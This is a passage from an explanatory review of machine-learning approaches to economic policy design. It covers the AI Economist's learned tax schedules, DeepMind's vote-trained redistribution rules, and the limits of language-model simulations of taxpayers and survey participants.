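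The choice of measure also changed which existing tax system looked better. A schedule based on economic theory always scored higher than the US federal rates on the utilitarian measure, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity.

### Why the learners destabilise each other

In the AI Economist, the agents and the planner that sets tax rates learn at the same time, so the problem each faces keeps changing. New rates change what an agent earns from the same work, and the welfare that a given set of rates produces depends on how the agents behave. Early in training, the agents act at random, and most of what they do takes labour and earns nothing. If the planner, also acting at random, taxes away most of what little they earn, they may learn that it is best to do nothing. The planner then cannot learn which rates would suit agents that work.

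The researchers dealt with this by introducing the difficulties in stages:

1. The agents practise without taxes, and the cost of labour rises gradually to its full level.
2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10% on every rate, and the cap rises to 100%.
3. The planner at first sets rates largely at random, so the agents learn to respond to many different schedules.
4. The planner gradually becomes free to pursue welfare, and everyone goes on learning together.

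The third and fourth stages depend on entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to what the planner is trained to maximise. The bonus is proportional to

entropy = −E[log π(a)]

where π(a) is the probability that the planner gives to an action, and E means the average over its actions. If it picks evenly among the 21 possible rates for a bracket, the entropy is log 21, or about 3.0. If it always picks the same rate, the entropy is zero. A large bonus keeps the rates random, and as the researchers shrink it the planner has more to gain from choosing well. The agents get a bonus of the same kind, so that they don't settle too early on one way of working.

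Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report in the journal version, *The AI Economist*, that the planner's reward still swung up and down early in training and started to improve only after about 30 million steps. When they shrank the bonus too quickly, the planner never improved, partly because it was learning from agents that didn't yet know how to respond sensibly to a tax. Real taxpayers also need time to adjust, so a government that revised its rates every few months could likewise be misled by their early responses.

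### A test with a known answer

In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best tax rate at each level of income:

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight that society places on an extra coin for people above that income, and the parameter a describes how incomes are spread around that level. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of about 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives about 12%. The formula's accuracy therefore depends on the estimate of e, which economists find hard to measure.

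Saez's formula suits an economy in which everyone decides once how much to work and nobody's decision affects anyone else. Zheng and colleagues simulated such an economy with 100 agents. The planner's tax rates closely matched the formula's, and there was no statistically significant difference in welfare between them. This is good evidence that the training works, at least on an easy problem.

The best tax system for Gather-Trade-Build is unknown, so the researchers could show that the planner beat other tax systems, but not that it had found the best one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that it has done so. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated runs in the same setting led to similar tax schedules, which is some reassurance, though the runs could all be missing the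 same better schedule.

### Beating the formula

In Open-Quadrant, a map with four connected areas, the planner beat the Saez tax by more than 8% on utilitarian welfare and more than 12% on equality times productivity when the economy had four agents. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Two sizes of economy are too few to show a trend, but it would be useful to know whether the advantage keeps shrinking as agents are added, since real economies are much larger.

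The 2020 paper by Zheng and colleagues reported a 16% gain over the Saez tax on equality times productivity. Compared with no tax, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Some of the 16% may be due to a poorly tuned Saez tax. In 2020 the researchers estimated the elasticity for the Saez tax by fitting a line to incomes and tax rates from the simulation. In 2021 they found that this method gave about 0.87 in the four-agent world, whereas the Saez tax worked best with a value of about 3. They used the better value for the later comparison, which makes the 12% more convincing.

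The two elasticities differ largely because the agents trade with one another. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled builder pays it. But that builder then buys less wood and stone, the prices of both fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes are far below that bracket. Saez's analysis omits this effect because it assumes that each person responds to tax independently. An analyst who studied each income group separately would miss it too. The planner can account for the effect without a model of it, because the effect changes the welfare score.

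The learned schedule did not resemble an ordinary tax system. In the four-agent world, its highest rates were on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest were on income just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues concede that "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of such schedules. A legislator who asked why someone earning 100 coins should pay a higher rate on the last coin than someone earning 300 could be told only that the schedule scored well in the simulation.

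The schedule also depends on the map. In another layout, water divides the map into two halves, and only one has wood. When the two best builders lived in the half with wood, the planner taxed income from 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84. It did the reverse when they lived in the other half. The researchers see this as a sign that the method adapts well, but it also means that a mistake about who has access to which resources could reverse the recommended schedule.

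### Agents that game the tax

High-earning agents learned to reduce their tax within the rules by earning a lot in one tax year and little in the next. They were not programmed to do this, but learned it because it raised their reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate is 60% on the first 160 coins each year and 20% on anything above. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 192 in tax. If it earns 20 in one year and 300 in the other, it pays 12 and then 124, a total of 136 on the same income.

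Zheng and colleagues distinguish such gaming from tax evasion, which was impossible because the agents couldn't hide income. Agents gamed the planner's schedule but not the US federal rates, which rise with income and so penalise uneven earnings. The gaming reduced the planner's revenue, but its schedule still raised the most revenue overall. The planner had learned while agents were gaming the tax, so its rates allowed for it.

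This may be the most useful result for people who write rules. Even an official who doesn't trust the planner's rates could test a draft tax by training agents against it and looking at how they avoid it. She could check each trick with a calculator. But the agents can only find loopholes that the simulator contains, and this one has no companies, trusts or foreign bank accounts.

### People in place of agents

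For the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people. They recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and put them in groups of four. Each group played a five-minute version of the game under four tax systems, in random order. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with their utility in the game.

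The learned schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape, did about as well as Saez on equality multiplied by productivity. Its lead on that measure was statistically significant only over having no tax. It beat all three alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. The two results come from separate batches of 51 and 60 usable games.

It is encouraging that a schedule learned from software worked at all on people. But the researchers had turned off trading because they couldn't design a trading screen that people found usable. They later attributed much of the planner's advantage over Saez to trade, so the planner had little chance to beat Saez in this version of the game. They also had to divide the bracket boundaries by three because people earned much less than the agents. Some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which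 the trained agents hadn't learned to do.

### Does this escape the Lucas critique?

The 2021 and 2022 papers state that the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt to whatever the planner does. The framework does avoid the error in Lucas's own examples. A model fitted to old data would assume that people work as much as before under a new tax, whereas these agents relearn how much to work.

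However, the agents can adapt only through the simulator's 50 possible actions, which don't include retraining, emigrating, investing, hiding income or voting for a different planner. Each agent's skill is fixed, so the simulation cannot show whether high taxes discourage people from spending years learning a skill. If they do, the planner may set the top rates too high. The agents' preferences are also assumed, and taxes cannot change how much they dislike work or how they feel about paying. Every agent has the same value of η and the same labour costs, which the researchers adjusted roughly so that incomes would be spread as in the United States in 2018.

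So the claim holds inside Gather-Trade-Build but doesn't carry over to a country. The players who trapped each other in corners had much the same options as the agents but used them differently. Rawat describes a difference between two fields that helps explain why the claim was so confident. Economists who work with data worry about whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Reinforcement learning researchers usually own the simulator that generates their data, so the question hardly comes up for them.

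In 2020 the researchers wrote that they did not endorse their tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2021 they wrote that the results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

### Fitting a simulator to the pandemic

Several of the same researchers then tried the method with real data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The agents were the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each choosing one of ten levels of restrictions. The planner was the federal government, which chose a daily payment between $0 and $55 per person. Payments soften the economic damage from restrictions, so states have a reason to be stricter.

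Each government maximised

F = α × H + (1 − α) × E

where H is a health index based on deaths, E is an economic index based on output, and α is the priority given to health. For the main comparison, the researchers gave each government the α that made its actual policy score highest. They fitted the simulator to data from 2020 on deaths, unemployment and restrictions.

In the simulation, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% over the real ones, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments were better off. The states imposed stricter rules at the start and relaxed them sooner. Far fewer people died, though unemployment was higher on average. Federal payments were about $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality.

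That last figure depends heavily on α. When the researchers quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, the planner's payments rose to $4.4 trillion, more than a hundred times the earlier figure. Data on the virus could not have settled which figure was right.

The simulator predicted unemployment moderately well but deaths poorly. It accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths in data from early 2021 that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. They also changed the assumed effects of restrictions on infection and jobs to see whether errors in those assumptions would eliminate the gains. The learned policies still outperformed the real ones in most cases, but not when both effects were far from the fitted values.

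This work is in one respect easier to check than the tax schedules, because the researchers used a simple model in which anyone can see how much each input pushes a state towards stricter or looser rules. More infections led to stricter rules and more vaccinations to looser ones, as a doctor would expect. The model also relaxed restrictions simply because time had passed, which is harder to justify. An official who noticed this could remove that input and retrain the model.

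The Lucas critique applies more strongly to this simulation than to Gather-Trade-Build. State governments adapt to federal payments, but the public doesn't adapt at all. Trott and colleagues used 2020 data to estimate how restrictions affect infections in each state, and the simulation keeps that effect constant, so people comply with a third lockdown as well as they did with the first. The researchers list this among their assumptions, along with a virus that never crosses state lines and governments that act rationally. They also acknowledge that the learned policies had the benefit of hindsight, since the simulator was fitted to 2020 data that wasn't available in March of that year. They call the study a proof of concept and "do not endorse using the AI policies learned in this simulation" for real policy.

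### Larger economies and rival governments

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, criticise the AI Economist for its small number of agents, thin basis in economic theory and lack of real data. Their simulator handles up to 10,000 households, which can save as well as work. It also adds a firm, a bank, and taxes on wealth and consumption. Its starting conditions come from a 2022 survey of American household finances. Here too, trained households learned to pay less tax, in this case by working and consuming less.

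TaxAI also gives a reason to distrust any single learned answer. Mi and colleagues ran seven learning methods on the same economy of 100 households, each aiming to maximise social welfare. The method that achieved the highest welfare produced an economy with about a sixth of the output per person of the most productive one. An official who had tried only one method would not have known how much the results differed. With 10,000 households, only two of the seven methods produced a result. Mi and colleagues warn against applying their work rashly to the real world.

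*LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the AI Economist's trained workers with language models playing people of different backgrounds. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of related work, discusses planners that use incentives or penalties to stop people from exhausting a shared resource such as a fishery. This is closer to what regulators do than setting taxes is.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, point out that both the AI Economist and TaxAI have only one government, so nobody can move money to a country with lower taxes. They simulate several governments that compete for capital. The capital flowing into a country in each period is

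−φ × (its capital tax rate − the average rate) × its capital

If φ is 0.5, a government whose rate is ten percentage points above the average loses 5% of its capital. Raising φ slowly during training keeps the learning stable, as introducing taxes gradually did in the AI Economist. With two governments, the new training method produced 4.1% more output and 5.0% less income inequality than a standard method. But the simulated investors don't learn; they always follow the formula, though real investors might not.

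Each government in this simulator maximises the logarithm of output multiplied by equality, where equality is one minus the Gini index and the logarithm applies only to output. Guo and colleagues use the logarithm to keep the numbers manageable, but it also makes the ranking of economies depend on the unit of money. Suppose one economy produces 100 dollars with an equality of 0.5, and another produces 50 dollars with an equality of 0.58. The first scores 2.30 and the second 2.27, so the richer economy ranks higher. Measured in cents, the same two economies score 4.61 and 4.94, so the poorer one ranks higher.

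## Redistribution rules trained on people's votes

Every planner trained on a fixed welfare formula depends on its designers' choices, which in Guo and colleagues' case included even the unit of money. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid choosing a formula themselves. They trained a planner to share out money in a small investment game so that as many players as possible would vote for its rule.

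### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds of an online game for real money. One player, chosen at random, receives 10 coins every round. The other three each receive the same amount every round, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately chooses how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the four.

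Each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, but if the rule divides the fund equally, the contributor gets back only 0.4. So each player earns most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

Koster and colleagues compared the planner's rule with three other rules named after positions in political philosophy. In the table, the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and three poorer players each contribute all 4 of theirs, for a total of 17 coins, which grows to 27.2 in the fund.

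| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. Even if everyone contributed all their coins, she would get back only 8.8 of the 10 she put in. In a first experiment with 756 people, poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat, which left less to share. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. They rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule leaves poorer players far behind. To win votes, a rule has to give the three poorer players enough to satisfy them while keeping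 the rich player contributing.

### From votes to a training signal

Training takes far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They collected 4,809 ten-round games in pilot experiments, according to the preprint of *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They then trained neural networks, the adjustable programs behind most modern machine learning, to imitate how people's contributions changed from round to round.

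The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a person's vote was R, the total that the person received from the fund divided by the coins they started each round with. The researchers therefore set

probability of voting for rule A over rule B = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

If R is higher by 1 under rule A, the player votes for A about 80% of the time. Raising R by 1 takes 10 extra coins over the whole game for the rich player but only 2 for someone who starts each round with 2, so it takes fewer coins to win poorer players' votes.

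The researchers trained the planner on simulated games played under its own rule and under the liberal egalitarian rule, adjusting the planner's rule to win more votes. They chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent because it had won a simulated tournament among mixtures of the three rival rules. After training, they tried the planner's rule on new people, added those games to their data, and repeated the process.

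The planner was still maximising a proxy, the researchers' formula for how people vote, even though they hadn't written a welfare formula. The voting formula leaves out the coins that players keep. A player who contributes 10 coins and gets 8.8 back counts as having gained 8.8, when she has lost 1.2. The researchers could find out only from real votes how much such errors mattered.

### What happened when people voted

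New groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted for one of the two. Each rule's share of the group's four votes set the probability that it would be used for four more paid rounds, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The learned rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule, and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule.

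The learned rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The researchers could see this because they had given the planner no memory of earlier rounds, which made its policy simple enough to chart in full.

Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could design a better rule. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won as referees. In groups where the poorer players received 4 coins, the learned rule won 62.4% of votes against the human referee. The referees were too reluctant to punish a rich player who gave little, and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The referees had practised for only a few games and might have improved with more.

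The close contest with the liberal egalitarian rule shows what a test on people adds to a simulation. The preprint gives the learned rule's predicted and actual vote shares for each level of inequality:

| Coins per round for each poorer player | Share predicted by simulation | Share among people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
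| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulation predicted that the rule would win narrowly in every condition. Among people, it won easily when everyone started equal and got fewer than half the votes when inequality was greatest. Some of this variation is chance, since each figure comes from fewer than 100 groups, and the researchers found no reliable preference either way when they combined the two most unequal conditions. But a designer who relied on the simulation would have been wrong about where the rule was popular.

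A second comparison tested whether the planner needed human data. The researchers trained another planner on simulated players that tried to maximise their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it learned to give nearly everything to the three poorer players. With real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone, and 57.2% of 736 people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human play. When players started with equal amounts, the two rules did about equally well.

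Koster and colleagues conclude that human data "may be crucial", but another experiment from the same laboratory complicates this. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a planner on self-interested simulated learners in a similar game, and its rule still produced higher earnings than the standard alternatives among 236 groups of people. That planner maximised total earnings instead of votes, which may explain the difference, because it was not rewarded for taking from the rich player to please the other three.

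### Learning how people vote

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a redistribution rule without the hand-written voting formula or the hand-picked opponent. The researchers began with an untrained rule and had each group play two games under it, then vote for the game they preferred. The two games differed only in how people behaved, but that was enough for a network to start learning what made people prefer one game to another. The researchers then trained a better rule on simulated players and voters, and recruited new groups to play under it. They ran seven such cycles with 1,656 people, at a cost of about $40,000.

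The final rule resembled the earlier one, which is some evidence that neither resulted from chance in its training. The final rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

This study also offers a practical response to the Lucas critique. Simulated players built from the early cycles became steadily worse at predicting people in later ones, because people's behaviour had changed with the rule. Collecting new data after each change kept the simulation up to date.

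### Sharing a resource that can run out

In the investment game, players' starting coins are reset each round, so one bad round does no lasting damage, whereas overusing a fishery or forest can. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which four people depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner allocates units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and how many to keep as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200 or recover from zero. The pool lasts indefinitely if everyone returns about 71% of what they receive.

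Here the planner's training signal was the total that players kept over 40 rounds, so the researchers had gone back to a fixed formula. They kept the method of training on simulated players, this time built from 537 human games, and then tested four allocation rules on 40 groups each:

- With equal shares, people could return nothing and still receive as much as everyone else. Only 5% of games ended with all four players still active.
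- With shares proportional to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing was shut out for good. The pool lasted in 60% of games, but never with all four players.
- An even mixture of the two kept all four players active in 30% of games.
- Under the learned rule, the pool lasted in 65% of games, and in more than half of those all four players were still active.

Players earned about 150% more under the learned rule than under the proportional one, the best of the other three. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The planner typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

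The researchers then wrote a simple formula to imitate this behaviour. If R is the size of the pool, a player receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (units the player last returned / units everyone last returned)

where w = (R/200)^22. A full pool is shared equally. At 190 units the formula shares about a third of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to returns, and at 180 it shares only a tenth equally. A shut-out player therefore gets back in only when the pool is nearly full, and then receives enough to take part properly.

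This formula earned people about as much as the learned rule and spread the earnings more equally. The researchers then retrained the planner on more data and compared it with the formula, testing each in 80 groups. The retrained planner produced higher earnings but more inequality. Players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

Part of that preference may come from the instructions. The researchers explained how the formula worked, but told people playing under the learned rule only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Still, the result shows that the rule that maximises earnings can differ from the one that maximises approval. It also suggests that a planner could be useful even if nobody wanted to put it in charge, because it could help people find a formula like this one. A legislature could debate such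 a formula and write it into a statute, which it could hardly do with a neural network.

### What if the majority is wrong, or unfair?

Counting votes ignores how much each person gains or loses. A rule that gives three players one extra coin each and costs the fourth ten coins would probably win by three votes to one. The minority can't count on the majority's goodwill either, since the strongest predictor of people's votes in the preprint's survey was which rule they thought would leave them better off.

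Koster and colleagues accept that majority rule can harm minorities. They argue that the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged are the majority, as in real income distributions, but this doesn't help a small group that is already badly off. They also suggest building protections for minorities into the objective, much as laws do. That could help such a group, but someone would have to decide whom to protect and how strongly, and voting was meant to keep researchers from making that kind of choice.

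The investment game also gives its rich minority an unusual protection, because a rich player who is treated badly can stop contributing, which leaves everyone worse off. The few passengers who depend on a bus route have no such leverage if most of a city's residents vote to cut it.

*Deep mechanism design*, a review by many of the same researchers, raises two further problems. Training on votes leaves out deliberation, in which people might change their minds after hearing from those a rule would hurt. People may also change their behaviour to influence a rule if they know it will be trained on what they do. An industry facing a new regulation would have much more reason to do this than players in a half-hour game.

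### Short games and small groups

People voted after about half an hour of play, and a rule that looks good for that long may do harm later. In the investment game, the vote at least decided the rule for four more paid rounds. The shared-resource game gives better evidence about longer-term effects. In its last experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. A vote after the first game would have come before much of this difference appeared. Holding votes later would make training take longer.

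The game also had only four players, far fewer than the population of a country. With equal sharing among 1,000 people, a contributor would get back 0.0016 of each coin instead of 0.4. The players could also see what each of the others had contributed, which taxpayers can't. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) addresses part of this problem by studying networks in which each member is also a local pool and exchanges are local. Testing more people on the same game would not show whether the results apply to a country, because such a test can reveal errors in the simulated players but not in how the game represents an economy.

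Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to develop policies, and say elected representatives would still decide whether to adopt them. But people have to live under unfinished rules while the method learns. Balaguer and colleagues consider it viable only where that is safe, and suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues propose correspondingly modest uses, including auctions, queues at amusement parks and rewards for contributing to online communities.

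## Testing tax policy on populations simulated by language models

Koster and colleagues needed thousands of recorded games to simulate the players of their investment game. Nobody has comparable records of how people behave under a tax schedule that no country has tried. But language models have learned from a lot of writing about work, money and taxes, and in 2025 two research groups used them to play both the taxpayers and the government in a simulated economy.

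### A hundred workers with biographies

*LLM Economist*, a paper mostly by researchers at Princeton University, simulates 100 workers, each with a skill level and a short biography. Skill determines hourly pay, and the distribution of skill matches incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. A language model wrote the biographies from statistics about the US population. One worker is a 32-year-old founder of a small technology company who feels that higher taxes punish success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who considers taxes a civic duty. The researchers matched characteristics such as age and occupation to the survey separately, so the population could include unlikely people such as a 19-year-old surgeon.

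The simulation is a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a rule, and the followers see it and respond:

1. The planner sets a rate for each of the seven US federal income tax brackets.
2. Each worker chooses between 0 and 100 hours of work a week, sees the result, and chooses again.
3. The government pays the tax revenue back in equal shares.
4. After 128 rounds, which make up a tax year, the planner reviews the results and changes each rate by up to 20 percentage points.

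The game reaches equilibrium when no worker would gain by changing their hours and no other tax schedule would produce more welfare once workers had adjusted to it. Workers took about 120 rounds to settle after a change in rates. Welfare reached 90% of the best attainable level when the planner revised the rates every 128 rounds, but only 62% when it revised them every 8 rounds.

The planner and workers all run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. The AI Economist adjusted its learners' parameters through two-level reinforcement learning. Here the parameters stay fixed, and the planner receives a written record of the best tax rates so far and the welfare they produced, then proposes new rates.

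In the main version, each worker tries to maximise

u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ × l^δ − φ × d

where c is income after tax and the equal payment, and l is hours worked. The constants η, ψ and δ set how quickly extra money loses value and how unpleasant work is. The last term is new. If the worker is dissatisfied with the tax system, d is 1 and the worker loses φ units of utility. Otherwise d is 0. The penalty is large enough that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves a worker's utility.

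The language model labels the worker as satisfied or not. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 keeps 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65, and pays about 22% of total income in tax, below a limit of 25%, so the model labels the entrepreneur as satisfied. The target and limit belong to a fictional character, and real entrepreneurs may have quite different ones.

The biographies may have less influence on hours worked. A sample message to a worker says that cutting labour reduced utility, so labour is too low. A worker who follows such messages is adjusting labour to increase utility under a formula that the researchers wrote, much as the AI Economist's agents did.

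### What the 93% gain means

The planner maximises the sum, over all workers, of utility divided by income before tax. A given amount of utility therefore counts five times as much for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $100,000. The weights also change with earnings, so a worker who cuts their earnings by 20% gets 25% more weight. Measured welfare then rises unless their utility falls by 20% or more.

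By this measure, the planner's schedule beat the US federal rates by 93%. A schedule labelled "Saez" beat them by 114%, although the abstract of *LLM Economist* presents the planner as an improvement on Saez. The label is misleading, because with seven brackets the researchers couldn't estimate a single elasticity for Saez's formula. Instead, they tried changes around the planner's own schedule and kept the best one. Such a search can hardly do worse than its starting point, but it does show that the planner missed a schedule about 10% better than its own. In a simpler version with three brackets and no satisfaction term, the researchers could apply the formula itself, and it also beat the planner.

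The 93% gain depends heavily on the dissatisfaction penalty. The penalty halves utility, so if the US rates displeased everyone and a new schedule pleased everyone, welfare would double even if no one earned more. It isn't clear how much of the gain arose this way, but one worker whose progress the researchers plotted began about 30,000 units of utility below the penalty-free level and ended close to it.

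The researchers also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that their own voting method poses the same danger to minorities. *LLM Economist* suggests that elections weaken the Lucas critique because they let the rules evolve with the economy. But electing a different planner doesn't make the simulated workers respond to new rules any more accurately.

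### A planner with its own idea of a good society

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households for 120 months. Each household has a name, age, city and job, and sees its wages, savings, tax rates and the price of goods. A typical one is Adam Mills, a 58-year-old in San Antonio who delivers newspapers for $567 a month. Each month, the model playing him, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, outputs his willingness to work and the share of his money he will spend, both as numbers between 0 and 1. Every three months, the model reviews his past decisions.

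The planner was shown everyone's income and wealth, along with past tax rates and their results, and was told to "build a society that you consider best for society". Wang and colleagues scored the outcome by multiplying equality by productivity, much as the AI Economist did, but measured productivity by average wealth. The planner was given figures for equality and productivity but no formula for combining them, so it had to choose how much weight to give each.

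The planner scored about the same as the US federal rates and a Saez schedule for the first 40 months, then moved ahead of both. A system with no tax did worst throughout. The planner kept most of its advantage with two other models, but this doesn't test whether the simulated households behave realistically.

Surprisingly, unemployment in the untaxed economy exceeded 10%, compared with 2% to 5% under the three tax systems, and average wealth was lowest. People who keep all their wages and receive no government payment would normally have more reason to work. In the AI Economist's simulation, productivity was higher without tax than under the planner. The difference could come from how wages and prices move in the newer simulation, or from how a language model simulates an untaxed worker. Comparing the simulated households with real ones might have explained the difference, but Wang and colleagues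 did not do this.

### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

The best evidence in favour of simulated people comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different texts to different groups and compare their answers. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States, had GPT-4 simulate the participants, and calculated each text's effect from the simulated answers. Many of the experiments appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised all the results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters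 achieved.

The high correlation is impressive, but it shows only that the predictions rise and fall with the real effects. A model that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation. Also, the participants were reading texts and answering questions, which is different from deciding whether to work overtime.

Models do much worse at imitating particular people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins" of real people, built by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the model knew only demographic facts such as age and income. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

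Some of the errors would matter for tax policy. The twins expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare than the people they simulated, and their answers often reflected knowledge those people lacked. They were also more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, so a planner that gives extra weight to the poor would be giving it to the people simulated less accurately.

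The twins' answers varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 31 models, reports an extreme case. On one survey question, 30 people gave answers from 1 to 4, with an average of 2.07. One model imitating them answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts. Its average of 1.99 was nearly right, but its answers showed almost none of the differences between people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that the typical spread of model answers in two large datasets was 49% and 58% of the human spread.

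To predict how people will respond to a tax, a simulation needs to match the spread of their behavior as well as the average. Suppose ten people each give up overtime when the tax rate passes a personal limit, and their limits are 31%, 33%, 35% and so on up to 49%. Raising the rate from 30% to 36% makes three of them stop. In a simulation with the same average limit but half the spread, the limits run from 35.5% to 44.5%, and only one person stops. The simulation would underestimate the response to a moderate tax rise and overestimate the response to a rise past 40%.

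Newer models have the opposite problem with some money questions. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on data from six US household surveys. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of a permanent 10% rise in income, whereas three leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, predicted 30% to 40%. The same models predicted that unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later in at least 94% of cases, but only half were.

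Huang and colleagues also found that small models did worst. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, had 30% more error on numerical questions than a forecast of no change. Llama-3.1-8B wasn't in the test, but this result is a reason to doubt a simulated society in which a model of about that size plays every person.

### Why matching known answers is not enough

Policymakers need a simulated population to predict how behaviour will *change*. The obvious check, comparing its answers with those real people have already given, can miss errors in the predicted change. Suppose people work 40 hours a week before a tax rise and 38 after it. A model that predicts 40 hours in both cases has smaller errors than one that predicts 45 and then 43, but only the second model predicts the two-hour drop.

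Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small commercial models on data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. The models matched individual answers almost as well as ordinary statistical regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. The estimated effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (a correlation of 0.10).

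Choosing a simulation for its realism could even lead to worse predictions. Li and Ji compared ways of prompting the models using data from people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before testing a new message. The prompt that best matched those people's answers made the predicted effects of messages *less* accurate in eight of nine cases. The largest errors were about actions rather than opinions, apparently because the simulated people acted on their belief in climate change more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in one model's simulation.

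*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with what people did in two field trials, in Sweden and rural Ghana, that tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination and measured it using official records. In the Swedish data held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

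The researchers then trained the models on a fifth of each trial, called the pilot, and had them predict the results for the rest. This brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. The table shows the typical error in the predicted effects, in percentage points, for the models and for forecasts that used no model.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
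| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

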